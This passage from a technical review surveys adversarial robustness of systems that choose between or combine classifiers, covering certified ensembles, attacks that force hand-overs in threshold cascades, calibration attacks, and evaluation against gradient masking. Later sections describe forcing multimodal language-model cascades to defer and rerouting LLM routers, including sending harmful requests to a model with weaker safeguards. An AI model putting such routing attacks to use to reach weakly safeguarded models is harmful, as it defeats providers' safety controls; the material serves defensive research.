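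These steps closely match the three zones. The certificate is valid because it uses the smaller radius, within which an attacker can change neither the choice of classifier nor that classifier's prediction. A cascade omits the radius for the choice.

The following ImageNet results use a ResNet-50 as the robust network, with σ = 0.5, and an EfficientNet-B7 as the standard one:

| Entropy threshold θ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | Certified accuracy, ℓ2 radius 1.0 | Pictures with a certified choice of the robust network, radius 1.0 |
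|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 83.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 32.6% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 0.2 | 75.4% | 41.2% | 35.8% | 47.8% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 44.4% | 39.2% | 62.8% |
| 0.6 | 57.2% | 48.8% | 42.0% | 97.4% |
| 1.0 | 57.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% | 100.0% |

A threshold of 0.1 looks like the best tradeoff. It keeps two thirds of the highest certified accuracy at radius 1.0 and loses only 3.4 of the 26.2 points of clean accuracy that separate the two networks. Low entropy is evidently a good guide to which answers the system can certify. At this threshold, 89% of the pictures with a certified choice at radius 1.0 also have a certified, correct answer, compared with 42% when the system always uses the robust network.

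These guarantees are still modest. At θ = 0.1, an attacker with an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 might defeat the system on up to 71.8% of pictures. That radius is also small, equivalent to changing every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel picture by about two thirds of one step out of 255, though an attacker could concentrate the change on fewer pixels. The robust accuracy of MixedNUTS on ImageNet isn't comparable with these guarantees, because it comes from attacks under a different norm and isn't itself a guarantee.

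Horváth and colleagues also tried training a separate network to make the choice. Entropy worked better in ACES, although the separate network had worked much better in ACE, an earlier design whose certificates don't rely on random sampling. Entropy also makes the system easy to adjust, because a developer can try any θ without running the networks again. Smoothing can certify any yes-or-no decision, so a margin threshold would be equally valid, but its accuracy would need testing.

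### When several margins support each other

Lipschitz bounds treat the two models separately, as if an attacker could cause the worst-case change in both at once. Yang and colleagues derive a finer condition for the max-margin rule by also considering the direction in which each model is vulnerable.

The theorem guarantees that the max-margin rule is right if the two models' signed margins for the correct class add up to more than zero. For example, suppose one model is right by 0.5 and the other ranks a wrong class first, 0.3 ahead of the correct one. The second model's top-two margin can't be more than 0.3, so the rule uses the first model's prediction.

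Let g₁ be the first model's probability for the correct class minus its probability for some wrong class, and define g₂ in the same way for the second model. The rule resists every ℓ2 perturbation shorter than r if, for every choice of wrong classes,

‖∇g₁ + ∇g₂‖ ≤ (g₁ + g₂)/r − 2βr

The constant β limits how quickly the gradient of any class probability can change from point to point. The proof approximates g₁ + g₂ with a linear function and uses β to bound the error. Replacing the minus sign before 2βr with a plus gives a condition that every robust system must meet, provided the correct class is always in each model's top two.

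For example, with two classes and g₁ = 0.5, g₂ = 0.3, r = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the right-hand side is 1.6 − 0.1 = 1.5. If both gradients have length 1 and point the same way, their sum has length 2. The condition fails, and so does the weaker one with a limit of 1.7, so an attack exists. If the gradients are instead at right angles, their sum has length 1.41, which is below 1.5, so the system is robust. The margins are the same in both cases, but when the gradients are at right angles, no single perturbation lowers both margins as fast as possible.

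Averaging the models' outputs benefits in a similar way. In RobBoost, Zhang and colleagues choose the weights of an average so that the models' sensitivities partly cancel. They warn that equal weights can't guarantee this when there are only a few models.

Under the same smoothness assumption, Yang and colleagues show that two equally confident models with gradients at right angles and very small β could have a joint radius up to √2 times as large as their individual radius. This result assumes that both models are already robust at the individual radius, so it gives no reason to expect a gain from adding a standard model to a robust one.

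The smoothness assumption also limits the theorem's use, because ordinary networks have such a large β that the certified radius would be close to zero. Averaging a model's probabilities over Gaussian noise limits β to 2/σ², but even then the condition can't certify a radius above about 0.71σ, because g₁ + g₂ can't exceed 2. Yang and colleagues therefore use the theorem to design a training method, DRT, and calculate the certificates by applying randomised smoothing to the whole system. DRT penalises pairs of models whose gradients add up to a long vector, and rewards large margins for the correct class.

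These are their certified accuracies on CIFAR-10. All the networks had adversarial training adapted to random noise, and each combined system has three of them:

| System | ℓ2 radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 68.9% | 54.4% | 34.8% | 21.9% | 15.7% |
| Max-margin rule | 71.4% | 57.6% | 36.2% | 23.9% | 16.2% |
| Average | 71.8% | 57.8% | 36.2% | 24.2% | 16.0% |
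| Max-margin rule with DRT | 72.6% | 60.2% | 39.4% | 30.4% | 20.1% |
| Average with DRT | 72.6% | 60.2% | 39.5% | 30.3% | 20.3% |

At the larger radii, most of the gain comes from training the networks together. Choosing by margin rather than averaging changes the result by at most 0.4 points. On ImageNet, DRT raised the max-margin system's certified accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4% at radius 3.0 but lowered it from 55.0% to 49.8% at radius 0.

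### Whether to choose or to average

Yang and colleagues argue that the max-margin rule is more robust than averaging when attacks transfer well between the models, and less robust when they don't. Suppose that, under attack, two models each give the correct class a probability of 0.5. One gives fox 0.4 and hare 0.1, and the other gives hare 0.4 and fox 0.1. Averaging gives fox and hare 0.25 each, well below the correct class. If the attack pushes both models towards fox instead, the average for fox is still 0.4, so averaging hasn't reduced it.

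This is only a tendency. The proof assumes that the models' probabilities for the correct class vary independently under noise and follow the same symmetric distribution, which is implausible for a standard and a robust model. Yang and colleagues used their formula to predict which method would have the larger certified radius on 1,000 real test pictures. The prediction scored 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

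*Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (Deng and Mu, 2023) studies average error instead of certificates. It compares averaging with a max combiner, which gives each class the highest probability that any model assigns to it, so the system returns the answer of the model with the highest maximum probability. With two classes, this is the same as the max-margin rule, but with more classes the two rules can choose different models.

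The theorem concerns ambiguous pairs, in which two examples from different classes lie very close together. On such pairs, combining two networks in either way gives a lower expected error than using a single network. The theorem assumes that the loss has limited curvature and that each network does reasonably well on these pairs. In particular, each network must have at least a 42.5% probability of confidently classifying one example correctly while wrongly assigning the other to the same class with a lower score.

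This result holds only on average over networks and pairs of examples, so it guarantees nothing about a particular picture under attack. The limit on curvature is reasonable for adversarially trained networks, which tend to have flatter losses, but a standard network may not satisfy it.

The theorem covers both ways of combining the networks, but they performed very differently in tests. Deng and Mu trained systems of eight small networks with several methods and attacked them with AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The max combiner had lower robust accuracy than averaging in all 20 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These are three of the CIFAR-10 results:

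| Training method | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, max | Robust accuracy, average | Robust accuracy, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 80.85% | 80.65% | 36.76% | 9.26% |
| CLDL | 84.15% | 83.69% | 37.04% | 15.30% |
| DVERGE | 85.12% | 84.89% | 39.20% | 35.15% |

Deng and Mu suggest that averages are statistically more stable. A more specific explanation is that, with a max combiner, an attacker needs to make only one of the eight networks wrong with very high confidence. The results also fit the argument about transfer, since these training methods encourage the networks to have different weaknesses. DVERGE, which loses only about four points, trains each network to resist attacks that work on the others, so probably fewer of its networks are easy to fool.

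## Attacks aimed at the choice of model

A system that chooses between two classifiers can fail on a picture that its robust model gets right everywhere within the attack radius. The attacker only has to make the system use the other model's answer. Under the max-margin rule, the attacker can do this by making the standard model confidently wrong, and in a cascade of certified models, by removing one model's certificate. The threshold rule ignores the standard model's confidence, but an attacker can still change the robust model's margin.

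### Two ways to beat the threshold rule

Under the threshold rule, which hands over when the robust model's margin is below τ, an attacker can make the system wrong in two ways:

- make the robust model wrong with a margin of at least τ
- push the robust model's margin below τ with a perturbation that also makes the standard model wrong

The first attack is harder than an attack on the robust model alone, because the wrong class has to lead by at least τ. The second can work even if the robust model is never wrong.

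Suppose the robust model classifies a picture of a cat correctly with a margin of 0.50, its lowest margin within the attack radius is 0.08, and τ is 0.10. The lowest margin is positive, so no attack within the radius can change the robust model's prediction. But at the perturbation where the margin is 0.08, the system uses the standard model instead. If the standard model classifies the perturbed picture as a dog, the system outputs "dog". Any perturbation within the radius that brings the robust model's margin below 0.10 and also fools the standard model is enough, so the attacker doesn't need to find the exact minimum.

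This attack is slightly harder against the mixing rule. If the standard model's output is one-hot, the attacker has to push it towards a class that the robust model scores almost as highly as "cat".

### The most that the choice can cost

We can put a limit on the damage by sorting pictures by m*, the robust model's minimum margin for the correct class:

- If m* is at least τ, the system always uses the robust model's answer, which is right.
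- If m* is between 0 and τ, the robust model is always right, but the system may hand over and fail.
- If m* is 0 or below, an attacker can already defeat the robust model, or at least force a tie.

The robust model's own robust accuracy is the share of pictures with m* above 0. The system's robust accuracy is at least the share with m* of τ or more. Subtracting one from the other gives

extra loss ≤ share of pictures with 0 < m* < τ

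If the robust model resists attack on 430 of 1,000 pictures, and 20 of those have a lowest margin below τ, the system resists attack on at least 410, so its robust accuracy is at most 2 percentage points below the robust model's.

The real loss may be smaller, because a perturbation that makes the system hand a picture over to the standard model doesn't always fool that model. The system can even be right on some pictures where an attacker can fool the robust model, if the robust model's wrong answers have margins below τ and the standard model is right.

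The same bound applies to the mixing rule, with (1 − α)/α as the threshold. We can also use it in reverse to infer how often the margin fell below the threshold. MixedNUTS lost 0.87 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, so on at least 0.87% of the test pictures, the robust model survived AutoAttack but its true lowest margin was below the threshold. The settings were chosen to keep this share to no more than 0.64%. A developer who calculates the bound from attacks can easily get one that is too small, because attacks tend to overestimate the lowest margin.

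### Attacks that leave the answers alone

Attackers can change a network's confidence without changing its answers. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) introduced an early attack of this kind. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) tested several versions in *Calibration Attacks*. Their underconfidence attack minimises the margin between the two highest class probabilities while keeping the predicted class the same.

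On CIFAR-100, the attack lowered a ResNet-50's average confidence (its highest class probability) from 0.916 to 0.465, while accuracy stayed at 88.1%. The attacker needed only the network's outputs and an average of 74 queries per attack. For a vision transformer, average confidence fell from 0.882 to 0.404.

Their overconfidence attack does the reverse, and raised the ResNet's average confidence to 0.996. This could also hurt a threshold system. When the robust model misclassifies a clean picture with a small margin, the system switches to the standard model, which can correct the mistake. An attacker who raises that margin above τ prevents the switch without having to change either model's answer.

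Lowering a classifier's confidence seems to be easier than raising it. For CIFAR-100 images with a confidence of about 0.9, the attacker needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower the ResNet's confidence by 0.1 and 36.5 to raise it by 0.1. For the vision transformer, the averages were 20 and 884.

These attacks are also harder to detect than ordinary ones. Obadinma and colleagues tested three existing detectors, scoring each on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On CIFAR-100, the detectors scored 0.90, 1.00 and 1.00 against the ordinary Square Attack, but 0.54, 0.90 and 0.71 against the underconfidence version.

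The networks in these tests had no adversarial training. The threshold rule depends on the robust model's margin, which should be harder to change, so the test results probably overstate how easily an attacker could force a hand-over under this rule.

A trained selector can be as vulnerable as a margin. In learning to defer, a separate network called the rejector decides whether a model or one of several experts should answer. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) attacked only the rejector and assumed that the perturbation did not affect the answers of the model or the experts, so all the damage in its tests comes from the rejector's choice.

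On CIFAR-100, with one model and three simulated experts, accuracy fell from 72.8% to 17.2% when the attacker simply tried to cause bad choices, and to 13.4% when the attacker steered pictures to an expert that knew only a few of the classes. As a defence, Montreuil and colleagues trained the rejector so that perturbations change the differences between its scores as little as possible. This lowered clean accuracy to 67.0% but raised accuracy under the two attacks to 49.8% and 64.8% respectively.

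Their assumption makes sense for a human expert, who would not notice such a small change to a picture, but it is too optimistic for two neural networks, because the same perturbation can change both which network is chosen and what the networks answer.

### Testing a system that blocks gradients

Attacks such as APGD follow the gradient of the system's output. With a hard switch, that output does not depend on the standard model while the robust model's margin is above τ, so the gradient gives the attacker no direction for making the standard model wrong. One-hot outputs cause a similar problem. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes them, so their gradient is zero nearly everywhere. If the attack fails, the developer can't tell whether the system is robust or the gradient was uninformative.

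Reshaping the logits can also block gradients. In the earlier made-up picture where five classes compete, with the CIFAR-10 settings of MixedNUTS, a small change in the top class's standardised logit changes its reshaped logit by only about 0.04 times as much. For the picture with a clear winner, the factor is about 77. The gradient is therefore weakest on pictures where the robust model is uncertain, which are the ones an attacker most wants to exploit.

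Bai and colleagues dealt with both problems by attacking a differentiable stand-in for MixedNUTS. Its score for class i is the logarithm of

(1 − a)·p_i + a·(0.9·q_i + 0.1·q′_i)

Here p_i is the standard model's probability before conversion to a one-hot output, q_i is the robust model's probability calculated from its original logits, and q′_i is the robust model's probability calculated from its reshaped logits. The weight a comes from the usual search for settings, with the clamp and the reshaping parameters switched off. The gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack use the stand-in to find perturbations, and the developer then checks whether those perturbations fool the real system. Square Attack doesn't need gradients, so it attacks the real system directly.

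On CIFAR-100, the system's measured robust accuracy was 42.97% when the stand-in used only the reshaped logits for the robust model, and 41.80% when it also included the original logits. The higher figure was suspicious even without this comparison, because it exceeds the 42.67% of the robust WideResNet alone. A combined system can in principle be more robust than its robust model, but a weak attack is the more likely explanation. Both tests avoided the one-hot output, so the 1.17-point difference measures only the effect of the reshaping. An attack with no stand-in might have made the system look even more robust.

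Square Attack is a useful check for misleading gradients, though it is better at revealing the problem than at measuring it. In the weaker test, it fooled the system on 12 pictures that had survived the gradient-based attacks, which suggests that the gradients were misleading. But those attacks had missed about 129 pictures that the full test found, including these 12, so Square Attack caught fewer than a tenth of them. In the full test, Square Attack found no extra pictures, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the gradients are good.

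Bai and colleagues also tried a second method, which keeps the real system's outputs and replaces only its gradients with those of the stand-in. It works with AutoAttack's existing code, so they used it for their RobustBench entry. The results were close, but always slightly higher:

| Test set | Attack on the stand-in | Real outputs with the stand-in's gradients |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69.71% | 70.08% |
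| CIFAR-100 | 41.80% | 41.91% |
| ImageNet | 58.50% | 58.62% |

For a threshold system, a developer can avoid the switch by attacking the two conditions for failure directly. Let s_std be the standard model's signed margin for the correct class. A perturbation forces a hand-over to a wrong answer if it makes

the larger of (m_rob − τ) and s_std

negative. In the cat example, m_rob − τ is 0.08 − 0.10 = −0.02. If s_std is −0.6, the larger value is −0.02 and the attack succeeds. If s_std is 0.3, the attacker should concentrate on the standard model next. This objective has a usable gradient even when the system is still using the robust model's answer. A second search should look for wrong answers from the robust model with margins of at least τ.

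The developer should also try perturbations made against each model alone. In theory, an attack on the whole system can find any perturbation that an attack on one model can, but in practice its search may miss some. In the mixture that Zhang, Xu and their co-authors tested, AutoAttack did more damage when it targeted only the standard network.

No independent attack appears to have lowered the robust accuracy reported for MixedNUTS. As of April 2026, RobustBench lists its lowest known robust accuracies as 41.80% on CIFAR-100 and 69.71% on CIFAR-10, and both come from the evaluation by Bai and colleagues. They tested their own system carefully, but outside attackers may not have tried.

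Better attacks lowered the measured robust accuracy of two other leaderboard entries. One CIFAR-10 defence, which adds a new block to an existing robust network, had a robust accuracy of 71.28% under AutoAttack and 64.20% when the attacker also used perturbations made against the original network. Repeated runs of Square Attack and one run of APGD lowered the robust accuracy of another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, from 18.50% to 7.40%.

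### Forcing a hand-over to a larger model

Many systems choose between models to save money rather than to resist attacks. In this kind of cascade, a small model answers first and hands over to a large one when its confidence is below a threshold. An attacker who forces a hand-over usually improves the answer, but the provider has to pay for the extra computation.

If the small model costs a fifth as much to run as the large one, a cascade that sends 10% of queries to the large model costs 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 times as much as always using the large model. If an attacker forces every query to the large model, the cascade costs 1.2 times as much as always using the large model, which is four times the planned cost.

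Liu, Zeng and colleagues (June 2026) showed in *FORCED DEFERRAL* that an attacker can do this to cascades of multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures. They used one pair of models from the Gemma family and one from the Qwen family. The attacker changed only the picture, adding a border that worked on many questions, and did not know the cascade's confidence score or threshold.

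They measured three confidence scores: the probability of the first generated token, which gives the answer; the inverse of perplexity, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the generated tokens; and the agreement between several sampled responses. All three fell. These are the averages on MMMU, a set of questions from many academic subjects:

| Small model | Confidence score | Clean | Attacked |
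|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Answer probability | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| Gemma | Inverse perplexity | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Gemma | Agreement | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Qwen | Answer probability | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Qwen | Inverse perplexity | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Qwen | Agreement | 0.48 | 0.24 |

Under most threshold settings, the share of queries sent to the large model rose to nearly 100%, even when the provider had planned for a small share. Blurring the picture had almost no effect on routing, and adding text that asked the model to question its own answer had only a moderate effect. JPEG compression was the most effective of three simple defences, but it did not restore normal routing.

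The attacker also got better answers. In the Gemma cascade, with a threshold meant to hand over 10% of queries, accuracy rose from 40.2% to 55.1% on MMMU and from 74.8% to 87.3% on a set of science questions. A provider who monitors only accuracy would therefore not notice the attack.

Liu and colleagues did not measure the top-two margin, but they argue that their attack should also lower it by spreading the small model's probability over more tokens. This is plausible but not certain, since a less probable top answer can still have a larger margin if the runner-up's probability is low enough.

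Their figures for answer probability provide some indirect evidence about the margin. If the model always generates its most probable token, as it does under their default settings, the margin is at most the answer probability. It is also at least twice the answer probability minus 1, because the runner-up can have at most the remaining probability. On MMMU, Gemma's average margin must then have fallen from at least 0.74 to at most 0.04, and Qwen's from at least 0.46 to at most 0.09. A margin threshold would probably not have protected these two cascades.

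An attacker can also target routers, which choose a language model before any model has answered. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) reports attacks that send queries to the stronger model even when the attacker does not know how the router works. *RerouteGuard* (2026) adds two other aims: sending hard queries to a weaker model to get worse answers, and sending harmful requests to a model with weaker safeguards. The second aim is closest to forcing a hand-over from a robust classifier to a standard one, because in both cases the attacker wants the model that is easier to exploit.

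### Gatekeeper

One possible remedy for unreliable routing is to train the small model to be confident only when it is right. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, propose a method called Gatekeeper, which fine-tunes an already trained small model with the loss

w · (cross-entropy on examples it gets right) + (1 − w) · (distance from equal probabilities on examples it gets wrong)

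The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for K classes equals log K minus the entropy. With ten classes, it is 2.30 if the model gives all the probability to a wrong class and 0 if every class gets 0.1. The first term keeps the model's confidence high on inputs it classifies correctly, while the second pushes the class probabilities on misclassified inputs towards equality, where the margin is zero.

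Rabanser and colleagues measure routing quality across every possible share of inputs that the cascade could hand over, starting with the least confident. For each share, they compare the cascade's accuracy with that of random hand-over and that of an ideal choice, which hands over the small model's mistakes first. The score is the cascade's average gain over random hand-over divided by the ideal choice's average gain, so random hand-over scores 0 and the ideal choice scores 1.

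A lower w improves routing but makes the small model less accurate overall, because it partly gives up on difficult examples. The following CIFAR-10 results come from Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, who trained a small convolutional network with Gatekeeper and used a ResNet-18 as the large model:

| Small model | Routing quality | Cascade accuracy |
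|---|---|---|
| Without Gatekeeper | 0.674 | Not reported |
| w = 0.1 | 0.861 | 58.4% |
| w = 0.5 | 0.743 | 90.0% |
| w = 0.9 | 0.686 | 92.2% |

The large model alone has an accuracy of 94.1%, and the small model without Gatekeeper has 75.2%. Routing quality is highest at w = 0.1, but the cascade is then less accurate than the original small model alone. With a fixed threshold, the system may accept too many answers from a small model that has become much worse, even when the ranking is good.

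### Ordinary corruption and suppressed hand-over

Gatekeeper trains the small model to identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong on data like its training data. In August 2026, Mitra and colleagues tested whether this still works when pictures contain noise, blur, weather effects or compression errors that were not chosen by an attacker. They used the cascade with w = 0.9, which accepts the small model's answer if its highest probability is at least 0.7.

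Adding noise to CIFAR-10 pictures lowered routing quality from 0.686 to about 0.35. The large model was still much more accurate than the small one (84% against 67% under the mildest noise), but the cascade could no longer identify the pictures that needed the large model. Mitra and colleagues estimate that poor routing lowered accuracy by about 19 points that the large model could have recovered.

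On CIFAR-100, the main problem under severe noise was instead that both models had less than 10% accuracy, so a perfect choice between them would have helped little.

A separate test used sequences of 30 frames in which the picture gradually changed. On CIFAR-10, the share of pictures that the small model handed over fell from 0.505 to between 0.34 and 0.39, when it should have risen, and the cascade's accuracy fell from 92.2% to between 80% and 85%. On CIFAR-100, the hand-over rate fell from 0.787 to between 0.59 and 0.62, and accuracy from 74.4% to between 51% and 59%.

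The cascade's answers also changed less often from frame to frame, which could make it look more reliable. A developer who monitored only this stability and the cost of running the system would see both improve.

These results concern the highest probability, but using the margin instead would not necessarily have helped. If the highest probability is at least 0.7, the runner-up has at most 0.3, so the margin is at least 0.4. A cascade with a margin threshold of 0.4 or lower would therefore have accepted every answer that this one accepted, including the wrong ones.

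Some of the reported figures are hard to reconcile. Under noise, Mitra and colleagues report cascade accuracy of about 38% to 58%, which is below the small model's 67% even at the mildest level. A cascade that routes better than chance should normally do at least as well as its small model. They also report that the CIFAR-100 cascade uses a tenth of the large model's energy, although it sends 78.7% of clean pictures to that model. The finding that corruption disrupts routing is plausible, but the size of the loss is less certain.

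The study is also a limited test of Gatekeeper. At w = 0.9, Gatekeeper had improved routing quality on clean pictures by only 0.012, so the noise had little improvement to undo. A lower w might hold up better, but the small model would be less accurate to begin with. Mitra and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold when pictures are corrupted, or correcting the small model's confidence before using it. Either might help with ordinary noise. A deliberate attacker would also target the component that detects corruption, so a developer would have to include it in the adaptive tests.
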